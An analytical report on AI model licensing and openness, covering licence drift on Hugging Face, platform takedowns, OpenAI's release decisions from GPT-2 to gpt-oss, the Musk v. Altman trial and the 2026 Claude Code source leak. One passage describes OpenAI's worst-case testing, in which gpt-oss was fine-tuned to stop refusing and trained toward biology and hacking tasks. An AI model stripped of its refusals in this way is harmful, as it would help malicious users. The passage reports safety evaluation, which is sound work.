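Many developers on Hugging Face make new models by adapting existing ones. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 1.86 million models and found 320,065 links between a parent model and a child adapted from it. The licence changed between parent and child in about 48,000 of these links (14.98%).

When the 20 most common licences were arranged in the order that best fitted the data, about 84% of the licence changes went forwards along it. The order begins with the Gemma licence and two of the Llama licences, and MIT and Apache 2.0 come later. The Gemma licence changed most often to MIT or Apache 2.0, even though it requires anyone who distributes a modified version of Gemma to include Google's agreement.

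The drift is broadly towards looser terms, although one RAIL label and a non-commercial Creative Commons licence come after Apache 2.0 in the order. Apache 2.0 and MIT account for over 60% of the licences that developers report on Hugging Face, so many of the unchanged licences had few restrictions to lose. The 85% figure therefore doesn't measure how often restrictions survive between models.

Laufer and colleagues think the pattern shows that developers feel pressure to be open more strongly than they fear legal enforcement. But software may have made some of the changes by filling in a licence that nobody deliberately chose, since about 30% of the derived models have descriptions containing phrases such as "automatically generated".

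### A missing label and a harmful use

A child model contains an altered copy of its parent's weights, so its developer has clearly passed on a version of them. But an application on GitHub may contain no weights, only code that names a model, which the user's computer downloads from Hugging Face when the program first runs. An MIT label on the GitHub repository may correctly describe the programmer's own work.

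In their 2025 audit, Jewitt and colleagues accept that an application's code can have a different licence from the model, but argue that machine-learning licences commonly require the application to include the model's terms as well. OpenRAIL-M imposes that duty on people who distribute the model or host it for others, and a programmer probably does neither by typing the model's name in the application's code. The figure of 0.4% therefore probably exaggerates how often people break these licences.

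Hugging Face lets developers require users to accept a licence and share their contact details before downloading a model, as Gorwa and Veale show with StarCoder's page. Anyone running an application that fetches StarCoder from that page must first agree to the restrictions, even if the application itself is labelled as MIT-licensed. Such an agreement is also easier to enforce than terms behind a link that nobody has to open.

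None of these studies examined what people did with the models. The 314 applications that dropped StarCoder's licence category may all be harmless programming assistants. A fraudster could leave a model's RAIL label in place and still use the model to write scam emails, and he would not appear in the data if he never published any code.

Even when a dataset or model has a licence label, the licence itself may be missing. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) examined datasets and models labelled with three common permissive licences, and found that 96.5% of the datasets and 95.8% of the models lacked the full licence text. Permissive licences require little more than that text and the copyright and attribution notices, so many developers are neglecting duties that take almost no effort. This suggests that developers who drop use restrictions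 are also mostly careless, rather than planning something the restrictions forbid.

### A singing Xi Jinping

A hosting platform can enforce a licence by removing the model, without going to court. Hugging Face was slow to develop rules for this. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher uploaded GPT-4chan, a language model he had trained on over 130 million posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board. Hugging Face had no content policy that covered it. Its chief executive first suggested that the model could stay if Kilcher added warnings and disabled the features that made it easy to try, but the staff eventually blocked access completely.

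By the summer of 2023 Hugging Face had a much broader policy, which restricted many kinds of harmful content as well as content that violated "an applicable License". That August it received a request to remove a model that apparently let users make recordings of Xi Jinping, China's leader, singing whatever they liked. The model was built on an existing voice-conversion system whose licence prohibited illegal, religious and political activities. Hugging Face's staff cited this clause when they took the model down.

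Gorwa and Veale report that Hugging Face initially concealed who had sent the request. After journalists covered their research, the company disclosed more and said that the request came from the rights holder. It remains unclear whether the rights holder acted under official pressure. Without any published request, Hugging Face also removed a related page named after Winnie the Pooh, a name commonly used to mock Xi. According to a 404 Media headline that Gorwa and Veale cite, singing models of Joe Biden stayed up.

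This is the clearest example in these sources of a platform removing a derived model because of a component's licence, and it is awkward for supporters of RAILs. The clause was in a custom licence and banned political uses, which many countries would consider legitimate for a satirical singing model. In 2021, GitHub had apparently refused a request from Beijing, based on Chinese law, to remove similar Xi voice models worldwide. A licence clause may have achieved in 2023 what that request had not. Hugging Face has no fixed list of licences it will enforce, so its staff may have to interpret whatever restrictions a developer writes.

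Removals of any kind were rare. By November 2023, Hugging Face's public list contained only ten takedown requests from governments and industry. Removal also did not always work. In 2019, GitHub took down versions of DeepNude, a program that made fake nude pictures of women, under its acceptable use rules, but copies were still on GitHub more than four years later.

### Who the restrictions might influence

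RAILs may do some good by establishing norms. McDuff and colleagues found that the restrictions in different licences share a lot of wording, which suggests that developers broadly agree on what to forbid. A French government centre that advises on digital regulation says it prefers very open models whose licences forbid unethical uses. A student who reads a licence's list of forbidden uses before starting a project might think twice about a questionable idea, though no study has measured how often this happens.

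The licences can also give Hugging Face grounds to remove a model, but its own rules already cover harassment, fraud, malicious software and many of the other uses that a typical RAIL licence forbids, and it didn't need a licence to block GPT-4chan. A licence adds most when the developer wants to forbid something the platform would otherwise allow. The Xi case shows that censors, and not only cautious researchers, can use licences this way.

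Licences that forbid harmful uses are probably most useful for deterring firms. A company with lawyers and customers has reasons to check a model's terms before building a product on it, as ChessBase learned with the GPL. An insurer is unlikely to base its pricing on a model whose licence explicitly forbids this when it can choose another. But the terms can deter only companies that see them, and a lawyer who sees only an MIT label has nothing to warn about. The losses that Jewitt's group measured therefore matter most for the users who would have been easiest to influence.

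*AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, a United Nations University report by Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026), describes recommendations for deciding which AI systems qualify as digital public goods, meaning open technology that serves development. The recommendations do not support RAILs as the main method of governance, particularly because use restrictions conflict with the definition of open source. They put more weight on evidence that the developer has tested the system for problems such as bias and poor security. Stinckwich and colleagues themselves consider licensing too weak to prevent harmful use after release.

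### Tracking terms and tracking behaviour

Some proposed tools would keep licence terms attached to a model. Jewitt's group built a prototype called LicenseRec, which compares an application's licence with those of the models and data behind it and suggests alternatives. It found at least one compatible licence for 86.4% of the conflicts between models and repositories. It cannot help when the conflict is inherent, such as when a developer wants to sell a product based on a model trained on non-commercial data. The developer then has to choose another model.

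Jewitt and colleagues (2026) propose that Hugging Face and GitHub display the licences of a model's sources beside its own and warn users about conflicts. This looks achievable because the top 10% of unlicensed datasets account for 89.5% of the cases in which a model acquired a definite licence that its data lacked. Clarifying the rights to a few famous datasets would therefore fix many labels. Jewitt and colleagues still advise owners who need compliance to add a contract or restrict access to the files, because a label does not enforce anything.

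Detecting forbidden uses is much harder. McDuff and colleagues call the available tools "severely lacking". A scanner can find a RAIL-covered model in public code, but it may not be able to tell whether the program using it teaches people or defrauds them. The researchers suggest creating a way to report violations. They also see promise in fingerprints, which let a developer recognise her model, and watermarks, which mark its output. These might let her show that a company's public service runs on her model, but she would still have to prove that the company used it for a forbidden purpose. If a group kept both the model and its output private, she would have nothing to test.

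Chae and colleagues would rely more on the platforms. They propose making users acknowledge safety information before downloading a model, rewarding responsible developers with better visibility, and delisting models that people repeatedly misuse. These measures could discourage casual misuse and make a notorious model harder to find, but they would not affect someone who already had a copy.

McDuff and colleagues expect that the lack of good tracking may lead developers to train models to perform badly at forbidden tasks before releasing them. Such training would at least affect users who never read the licence, for as long as they could not undo it.

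## OpenAI: from a promise of openness to closed models

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has controlled its technology much more by deciding what to publish than by using restrictive licences. Over ten years it has shared research freely, released one model in stages, sold access to other models while keeping their weights private, and given some weights away. A lawsuit has made many of its founders' emails public, so outsiders can compare OpenAI's public reasons with what its founders said privately.

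### What the founders said

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. Its founders included Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever. Their first concern seems to have been Google. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces a May 2015 email in which Altman told Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI anyway, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first.

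In its founding statement, quoted by Fortune (2015), OpenAI said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts or code, and would share any patents. The statement favored openness but was vague. OpenAI's certificate of incorporation was no firmer, saying that it would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable".

The statement also exists in two versions. In the copy on OpenAI's website (OpenAI 2015), AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible", while *OpenAI Announced* (Conn 2015) reproduces the press release with the ending "as is possible safely". The extra word matters because it would mean that the founders had from the first day reserved the right to hold things back. Its absence from OpenAI's own copy is odd, since it is the qualification that would help the company most.

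Sutskever explained the reservation in an email on 2 January 2016, which Internal Tech Emails reproduces. Earlier in the chain, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind had asked Musk for his counter-arguments to the essay *Should AI Be Open?*. Sutskever considered a hard takeoff, in which an AI's abilities increase very quickly. He argued that if this happened, and a safe AI were harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything would make it easy for someone unscrupulous with an overwhelming amount of hardware to build the unsafe kind.

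Ilya Sutskever concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from the finished technology, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk agreed, replying "Yup."

OpenAI (2024) published this exchange after Musk sued, as evidence that he had known the mission did not mean open-sourcing AGI. The main text of its post cuts Sutskever's sentence short. VentureBeat quotes the rest, in which he called sharing everything the right strategy for the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". OpenAI had to compete for researchers with much richer companies, and Sutskever testified in 2026 that he had turned down $6 million a year at Google to join (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). So in private he defended early openness partly as a way to hire people and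 later secrecy as a matter of safety, which is almost the reverse of what critics usually suspect.

OpenAI announced its change of direction in its Charter, in April 2018. The company said that it currently published most of its AI research, but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It would instead share more research on safety, policy and standards. The Charter gives no commercial reason for publishing less. Yet by OpenAI's later account, its leaders had realised in early 2017 that AGI would take billions of dollars a year, and had agreed with Musk late that year that they needed a for-profit company to raise the money.

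### GPT-2, released in four steps

GPT-2 was a language model OpenAI trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the web. Given an opening sentence, it could often add several fairly coherent paragraphs, which was impressive in February 2019. OpenAI released a research paper and a small version of the model with its announcement, *Better Language Models and Their Implications* (2019), but withheld the largest version, the training data and the training code.

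OpenAI feared that people would use the full GPT-2 model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages, though it had no evidence that anyone was about to do so. It said it was not sure that withholding the model was the right decision, and called the decision an experiment in how AI researchers might handle publication. It released the rest of the model over the next nine months.

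| Date in 2019 | Largest version available to the public |
|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters |
| May | 355 million |
| 20 August | 774 million |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion (the full model) |

Between releases, OpenAI watched for misuse and let outside research groups study the larger versions under a legal agreement. It also talked to people building copies. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced in June that he would publish his own 1.5-billion-parameter version, but changed his mind after discussing it with OpenAI's staff and others. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none had yet released a full-size model.

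That restraint ended two days later, on 22 August, when Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two young computer scientists from Brown University, published their replication in *OpenGPT-2: We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too*. They had adapted the public code of Grover, another language model, and collected web pages using the method in OpenAI's paper. The computing would have cost about $50,000, but Google provided it free under a programme for researchers. They reported results similar to OpenAI's. They argued that others could do the same, and that releasing the model would therefore help people defend themselves, because large language models were the best tools for recognising machine-written text.

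OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model that November and reported what it had learned. Researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text on a ten-point scale. The full model averaged 6.91, only slightly above the 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version, while the 355-million-parameter version averaged 6.07. A group at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to produce propaganda for their ideology. OpenAI's own detector recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time, but OpenAI did not consider that good enough to use alone. OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

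OpenAI had good reason to be cautious about its detector. Suppose one post in a hundred is machine-written, and the detector classifies both human and machine-written posts correctly 95% of the time. In 10,000 posts, it would flag 95 of the 100 machine-written ones, but also 495 written by humans, so only about 16% of the flagged posts would be machine-written.

### What nine months could buy

The delay could not keep GPT-2 from anyone with skilled staff and $50,000. The paper explained the method, and the design was largely a bigger version of one OpenAI had already published. A government that wanted the model in March 2019 could probably have had it by the summer. The delay held up only people with neither the skill nor the computers, who waited a little over six months, until the Brown replication.

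This is roughly the group that OpenAI was worried about, since spammers rarely train their own language models. The delay also gave researchers time to build detectors and test how persuasive the generated text was before the full model was public. Another advantage of a staged release over both secrecy and immediate publication is that OpenAI could have withheld the larger versions if the 355-million-parameter one had caused a wave of fraud.

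But a staged release works only if the harm at each stage is visible, and OpenAI was no better able to see private misuse of GPT-2 than Meta would be with LLaMA. GPT-2's uneventful release also doesn't show that a delay would contain a more dangerous model, because people would try harder to copy it.

### Why OpenAI closed GPT-3 and GPT-4

In May 2020 OpenAI described GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. In June it began selling access to the model through an API, rather than releasing it in stages as it had GPT-2. The API let a customer's program send text to the model on OpenAI's computers and receive an answer.

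OpenAI gave three reasons for not publishing the weights. The first it listed was that selling access would help pay for its research, including work on safety and policy. It also said that the model was so large that few organisations other than big companies could have run it, and that OpenAI could cut off a customer who misused the model.

The third reason is sound, and OpenAI did control early use by requiring customers to apply and reviewing what they planned to build. But that September OpenAI gave Microsoft, which had invested $1 billion the year before, an exclusive licence to GPT-3's underlying technology. Concern about misuse does not explain why the licence had to be exclusive. Musk wrote on Twitter that this seemed like "the opposite of open" and that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI.

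OpenAI had at least published a long paper on how GPT-3 worked. The public waited about two years for an open model of that size, compared with six months for GPT-2. The wait ended in July 2022, when BigScience released BLOOM, which was slightly larger than GPT-3. By then Leahy, who had held back his copy of GPT-2, had co-founded EleutherAI, a volunteer group that built and published open models.

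When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it also stopped explaining how it built the model. The technical report gave test results and described the model's risks at length, but left out its size, design, hardware, training data and training method. OpenAI's stated reasons were "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Before the release, OpenAI had spent about six months testing the finished model and making it safer, with help from more than 50 outside experts.

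Sutskever told The Verge that safety was "not yet as salient a reason" for secrecy as competition, though he expected that to change as models became more powerful. GPT-4 had taken almost the whole company a long time to develop, he said, and many companies wanted to do the same. Asked about OpenAI's earlier openness, he said, "We were wrong." He thought that within a few years everyone would find it obvious that open-sourcing AI was unwise.

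### gpt-oss and the return of open weights

Less than two years later, Altman said nearly the opposite. When a Reddit user asked on 31 January 2025 whether OpenAI would consider releasing model weights, he answered that he personally thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy. He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that this wasn't its highest priority. DeepSeek had published R1 eleven days earlier, and Altman conceded in the same session that OpenAI would have less of a lead than in previous years.

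On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. The larger has 117 billion parameters and runs on a single data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller has 21 billion and fits on a good home computer. OpenAI released both under the Apache 2.0 licence, with a short usage policy in which it mostly asks users to obey the law. It kept almost no control through the licence and relied on checking beforehand that the models were not too dangerous to give away. It had postponed the release twice that summer, the second time for more safety tests. Altman explained that nobody could pull the weights back once they were out.

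In one test, OpenAI's researchers assumed that gpt-oss's safeguards would fail. They first trained the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, as a malicious user might, and then tried to make it as harmful as they could in biology and hacking. For biology, they trained it on tasks relevant to creating biological threats and let it search the web. For hacking, they trained it on exercises in which it had to break into a computer system to find a hidden text. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

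Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of danger in both fields. The retrained model was slightly better at biology than existing open-weight models, but on most tests at least one of those models came close to matching it. OpenAI concluded that publishing gpt-oss would not add much to what malicious people could already do.

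This is a far better way to decide than guessing about spam, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, and it directly addresses the problem that outsiders can retrain published weights. But attackers have years to find better methods than OpenAI's researchers used in a few months. Also, if every developer may publish a model that is only slightly more dangerous than the best one already public, a series of harmless-looking releases can add up to an increase in danger that nobody would have approved in a single step. The comparison with o3 gives some protection against this, because that limit doesn't change when a rival publishes a model.

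### Is safety a pretext?

Critics have often accused OpenAI of citing danger to justify ordinary commercial secrecy. If that were true from the start, its founders would have been unlikely to worry about danger in private, before they had anything to sell. Sutskever's 2016 email is therefore good evidence against the strongest version of the charge. GPT-2 doesn't fit well either. OpenAI sold no language models in early 2019, and it gave the full model away in the end. (It did announce a for-profit arm a month after withholding GPT-2, and alarming headlines about the model were excellent publicity, so suspicion was understandable.)

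A pretext also has to hide the real reason, and OpenAI was mostly open about its commercial reasons. It listed revenue first among its reasons for keeping GPT-3 closed, and the GPT-4 report listed competition before safety. The Charter deserves the criticism more, because it doesn't mention money.

The critics have a stronger case over the details of GPT-4. A fraudster gains nothing from learning how many parameters the model has. That information helps other developers, so keeping it secret improves safety only by slowing them down. This might be worthwhile because, as Bostrom argued, a careful developer can use a lead to finish its safety work. But the same secrecy protects OpenAI's profits, and outsiders cannot tell the two motives apart, even when the company explains them. According to KTVU's *Live updates* on the 2026 trial, jurors heard that OpenAI had removed the open-source wording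 from its certificate to avoid accelerating competitors' progress. It is unclear from KTVU's summary whether Altman or OpenAI's lawyer gave this reason, and either could have meant it as a point about safety or about business.

OpenAI's motives are easier to judge when safety and profit would lead to different decisions. By August 2025, OpenAI had released the weights of gpt-oss, a much more capable model than GPT-3, so fear of misuse could no longer explain why GPT-3's weights were still private. Perhaps OpenAI worried about lawsuits over the training data, or saw no benefit in publishing an obsolete model, but neither is a safety reason. Safety seems a better explanation for OpenAI's decision to postpone gpt-oss for tests, since the delay brought some bad publicity and no obvious profit.

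OpenAI's official mission has changed too. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, found that the 2024 version replaced several sentences with one about AGI benefiting all of humanity, and no longer mentioned safety. This may reflect a change in priorities, but what a company tests and withholds is better evidence of its priorities than one sentence in a filing.

Overall, safety looks like a sincere reason for withholding GPT-2, a real but convenient one for GPT-3, and a secondary one for the silence about GPT-4. OpenAI's safety argument grew more plausible as its models improved, and so did its financial interest in secrecy. That makes it hard to take the company's word for either. An outside inspector with access to the private details could judge whether a particular secret protects the public, much as Krakovna's proposal for partly open AI needed someone to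 check that the published goal was the real one. (The section on keeping closed models from thieves and unapproved users describes the restrictions on GPT-6 Astra.)

### What Musk's lawsuit established

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018, founded a rival company, xAI, in 2023 and sued OpenAI in 2024. In his complaint, he called OpenAI a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft, as Fortune (2024) reported. He later dropped that suit and filed a new one in federal court. Under his main legal theory, charitable trust, a recipient who accepts money for a specific charitable purpose has to use it for that purpose. Musk had given OpenAI $38 million.

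Musk said he gave the money on the condition that OpenAI be open source and remain a non-profit. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, was never convinced that a trust with those terms existed. When she refused to block OpenAI's restructuring before trial, she called the question "a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. In January 2026 she still found the evidence unclear but thought there was enough for a trial, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026).

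The three-week trial was mostly about the non-profit term. The most damaging document was a private note from 2017, in which Brockman wrote that if OpenAI became a for-profit within three months of claiming commitment to the non-profit, "then it was a lie". OpenAI replied in *The truth Elon left out* (2026) that Musk had quoted Brockman's journal selectively. Sutskever testified that nobody had ever promised OpenAI would stay a non-profit.

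Openness got less attention. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, complained to the jury that OpenAI "was no longer open source", according to ABC7 Bay Area's *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, answered that if Musk really believed AGI required a non-profit, open-source company, he would have set up xAI as one. This is a fair point about his sincerity, though a donor can enforce a condition without following it himself. The "Yup" email hurts his case more because it concerns the promise he says OpenAI made.

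The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had made that promise. On 18 May 2026, after about two hours, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted their advisory verdict and dismissed the claims, as AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* explains that if jurors found the claim out of time, they had to skip the question on the verdict form about whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust.

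The cut-off dates for Musk's three claims were August 2021, August 2022 and November 2021, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*. OpenAI had closed GPT-3 and licensed it to Microsoft in 2020, before all three dates, and Musk had complained publicly at the time. The jurors gave no reasons, but a promise of openness is hard to enforce when a company abandons it gradually, because a donor who waits for a pattern to avoid looking hasty may miss the deadline to sue.

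A licence gives people firmer rights than a founding statement does. Anyone who downloaded gpt-oss can keep using it under Apache 2.0 whatever OpenAI decides next, but its 2015 statement gave the public no right to any future model.

The case was still unresolved at the end of 2026. Musk said he would appeal, and asked the judge for a separate final judgment on the dismissed claims so that he could appeal immediately. According to Mondaq, as of August she had not granted one and he had not filed an appeal. In late November, Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) still reported only that he had said he would appeal. In his remaining claims, Musk accuses OpenAI and Microsoft of restricting competition, and OpenAI has countersued. MLex (2026) reports that in July the judge appointed a mediator for all the unresolved claims. A separate competition lawsuit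 by Musk's companies against OpenAI is due for trial in Texas on 15 March 2027, but it concerns ChatGPT's place on the iPhone, not the promise of openness.

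## Claude Code: secret source code published by mistake

Anthropic sells Claude Code, a tool that writes and edits software on request, and keeps its source code secret. On 31 March 2026 it accidentally published about 512,000 lines of that code. Anthropic kept control of its model weights, whereas Meta had made LLaMA's code public and lost control of the weights. Takedown notices are best suited to material like source code, but Anthropic still could not undo the leak, partly because a programmer had used another company's AI to rewrite the tool overnight.

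### The wrong file in an update

Claude Code runs on the customer's computer, and Anthropic distributes it through npm, a public registry for software packages. Before each release, Anthropic's engineers convert their code into a form that computers can run but people find hard to read. The conversion can also produce a source map, a file that links the finished program to the original code so that engineers can trace faults. Anthropic's conversion tool makes full source maps by default, and according to the security company Trend Micro, nobody had set the release to leave them out. Version 2.1.88 therefore included a 59.8-megabyte source map, as APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak* reports.

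Security researcher Chaofan Shou quickly found the file. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) quotes a statement from Anthropic that called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach" and said it had exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, said that releases involved a few manual steps and that staff had got one wrong. In a tweet quoted by Futurism, he said the solution was more automation, with Claude checking the results.

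It was the second such leak. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* that an early version had exposed its code in a similar way in February 2025. Anthropic sent a takedown notice the following month, which GitHub (2025) applied to 438 repositories. The repetition could matter in a trade-secret case, where Anthropic would have to show that it had taken reasonable steps to keep the code secret. Anthropic told Nolan that nobody had bypassed its normal release safeguards, but if so, they were inadequate.

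### A harness without a model

The leaked code was Claude Code's harness, the software that connects a language model to a programmer's files and tools. The harness sends the model the user's request along with instructions and relevant files. It then carries out the action the model chooses, such as running a test, and returns the result to the model, repeating this process until the job is done. Outsiders had already worked out parts of the design, but the leak was the first to make clear how Claude Code assembles the model's input, according to *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* (Jenkins, 2026).

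The code also contained features that Anthropic had built but not released. One would have Claude review its last session and apply the lessons in later ones, and another would let it keep working while the user was away. Futurism mentions a cartoon companion that reacts to the user's code and a filter that records when users swear.

The leaked code did not include Claude's weights. The harness sends its requests to a model on Anthropic's servers, where Anthropic can charge for them or refuse them. A competitor could use the code to build a better tool, but only around its own model. A more worrying possibility for safety is that details of Anthropic's internal systems might help sophisticated attackers get around its safeguards, as Roy Paz, a researcher at LayerX Security, told Nolan.

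### Eight thousand removals, 97 intended

GitHub users were sharing copies within hours. Late that Tuesday, Anthropic sent GitHub a notice naming a repository posted by the user nirholas and nearly 100 of its forks, according to Briefly's *Anthropic says its leak-focused DMCA effort unintentionally hit legit GitHub forks*. GitHub disabled the entire network of about 8,100 repositories.

Many of the repositories taken down were legitimate forks of Claude Code's public repository, which Anthropic maintains. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that a developer known as Theo lost a fork that contained no leaked code, only his edit to one of the tool's skills. Cherny said the excessive takedowns were "not intentional". Within hours, Anthropic asked GitHub to limit them to the nirholas repository and 96 named forks.

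Anthropic therefore stood by about 1.2% of the removals. The Wall Street Journal reported more than 8,000 "copies and adaptations", and Slashdot's *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedown Requests To Remove 8,000+ Copies of Claude Code* repeats that figure, but it seems to describe the whole network before the correction. Accounts of 8,100 separate notices also look wrong, since GitHub disabled the network in response to a single notice.

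Notices against large networks can easily cause errors on this scale, and innocent users lose their work before they can complain. Jenkins cites GitHub's figures for 2025, when 2,661 notices affected 47,288 repositories, or about 18 per notice.

The notice also covered only GitHub. wshoffner.dev's *Anthropic Leaked Its Own Source Code and May Not Own It*, a personal blog post, claims that people had put copies on decentralised platforms that do not respond to takedown notices. If so, Anthropic faced the same problem as Meta did with LLaMA's torrents, despite having a stronger copyright claim.

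### Claw-code

Sigrid Jin, a Korean developer and a very heavy user of Claude Code, woke at four in the morning to messages about the leak. His girlfriend worried that Anthropic might sue him for having the code on his computer. By his own account, *Rewriting Project Claw Code* (instructkr, 2026), he responded by rewriting the core features in another programming language, Python, and publishing the result as claw-code before sunrise.

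Jin used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, with extra software that let several AI agents work on the job and review one another's code. The agents handled the work from reading the structure of the original harness to writing Python code with tests.

*AI Code Leak Exposes The Fault Lines Of Copyright*, a lawyer's analysis (Freire, 2026), describes the Python version as a translation of the entire codebase. But Jin wrote that it was not yet a full replacement and had fewer working parts than the original. Several of the modules he listed only catalogued the original's commands and tools or reported on the progress of the rewrite. The night's work produced the beginnings of a substitute and attracted a great deal of publicity.

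The popularity figures vary. Jin's page claimed 50,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, within two hours. ghtrends' *Treat the README warning as the product boundary* (2026) records about 39,900 on 31 March, and Freire gives 100,000 within a day.

### Was it a clean room?

Jin described claw-code as a "clean-room" rewrite that copied no proprietary source. In a traditional clean-room rewrite, one team studies the original program and writes a specification. A second team, which has never seen the original code, uses only the specification to write a new program with the same functions. *License Laundering with a Large Language Model* (2026) gives the example of Compaq's copy of the basic software in IBM's personal computer.

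Copyright covers only a program's expression, the particular way its authors wrote it. If the second team's code happens to resemble the original, the company can use the separation as evidence that the programmers had no opportunity to copy it.

Claw-code does not meet the clean-room standard, because the agents that wrote the Python had read the original's structure. Jin wrote on the same page that he had "originally studied the exposed codebase", and that the repository had at first contained the leaked files. The project included a command for comparing the new version with a private copy of the leaked archive, and Jin reported that the two now matched more closely in their file layout and lists of commands.

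Without a clean room, Jin could not use the easiest defence and a court would have to compare the programs, but that does not make claw-code illegal. Freire explains that a translation into another programming language can infringe if it carries over protected expression, which may include a program's structure as well as its literal lines. *Anthropic Code Crisis Creates Copyright Contradiction* (Ball, 2026) therefore goes too far in suggesting that copyright stops applying once somebody changes the order of a program's operations. If Jin took only functions and general ideas, though, Anthropic would have no copyright claim against the rewrite.

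Jin could also argue fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without the owner's permission. Courts have allowed companies to copy code to make compatible products, and in *Google v. Oracle* the Supreme Court let Google reuse part of the interface to the Java programming language. Freire thinks the usual factors would favour Anthropic, because the code was unpublished, people copied practically all of it and a close rewrite competes with the original. This seems right for the direct copies but is less clear for claw-code, since nobody has publicly established how much protected expression it contains.

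Even a proper clean-room rewrite would not settle the question of trade secrets. Someone who writes a specification from files he knows a company leaked by mistake may be misusing a trade secret, even if the team writing the new code never sees the original.

### Code that an AI wrote

Anthropic's own copyright claim also has a weakness, because Claude reportedly wrote about 90% of Claude Code. This raises the same doubt about human authorship as model weights do. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a computer scientist tried to register a work with his AI as its author. The courts ruled against him, and in March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

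That case settles little about Claude Code, because Thaler had named the machine as the author. Anthropic could argue that its engineers used Claude as a tool. Ball traces this argument to an 1884 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a photographer's copyright in his portrait of Oscar Wilde because he had chosen the pose and styling. It is still uncertain how much a person must contribute to hold copyright when an AI writes the text. *Allen v. Perlmutter*, which was pending when Ball wrote in April, concerns the Copyright Office's refusal to register a work that someone made with hundreds of prompts.

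Freire argues that a 90% AI-written tool can still have some copyright protection. The engineers may own the parts they wrote or revised, and their creative choices in selecting and arranging the rest. This would probably be enough against somebody who posted all 512,000 lines unchanged, since that copy would include every human contribution. It would be much less useful against a Python rewrite, because Anthropic would have to identify which human choices had survived in it.

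People probably decided more of Claude Code's architecture than of its individual lines, so the architecture may be Anthropic's best evidence of human authorship. Jin said that he had captured the harness's "architectural patterns". But architecture is also the part of a program that courts are most likely to treat as a functional idea, so copyright protects it least.

Anthropic can avoid most of these questions by sending a takedown notice, because GitHub does not ask who wrote each line before it disables a repository. Authorship would come up only if a user contested the notice and Anthropic then sued. Anthropic may prefer not to risk a ruling that much of its code has no copyright.

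### The same trick against copyleft

Earlier that month, programmers had argued over whether rewriting a program with AI could free it from a copyleft licence. The program was chardet, a Python library that works out how a text file encodes its characters. Mark Pilgrim created it in 2006 and released it under the Lesser GPL (LGPL), which lets closed-source programs use a library but keeps modified versions of the library under the same licence. Dan Blanchard, its maintainer since 2013, wanted to get chardet into Python's standard library, but the licence was an obstacle.

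Blanchard had Claude Code rewrite the library in about five days and released the result under the permissive MIT licence. He reported that it ran 41 times as fast. He also ran a plagiarism detector, which found an average similarity of 0.04% to the old code, according to ShiftMag's *License Laundering and the Death of Clean Room*.

Pilgrim returned to the internet after a long absence to object. LWN quotes him as saying that the maintainers had "ample exposure" to the original and therefore no right to change its licence. The programmer Ronacher (2026), who admits that he had long wanted chardet under a looser licence, says Blanchard gave Claude only the library's interface and its tests. But Blanchard's own account includes transcripts of each time Claude touched the old code. He also acknowledged that Claude "already knows chardet".

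This last point is a problem for anyone who wants to use an AI as the second team in a clean room, because a language model was probably trained on most well-known open-source programs. The company can keep the old files out of the session, but it cannot show that the model was never trained on them.

Richard Fontana, the Red Hat lawyer who co-wrote version 3 of the LGPL, nevertheless saw no basis for keeping the new chardet under the LGPL. In a comment that Willison (2026) reproduces, he noted that nobody had identified any protected expression from the old versions in the new one. I find Fontana more persuasive than Pilgrim, because someone who has seen a work could copy it but hasn't necessarily done so. But Fontana's opinion is not a court ruling, and the low similarity score doesn't rule out copied structure, because it mainly measures the text of the code.

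### What a cheap rewrite changes

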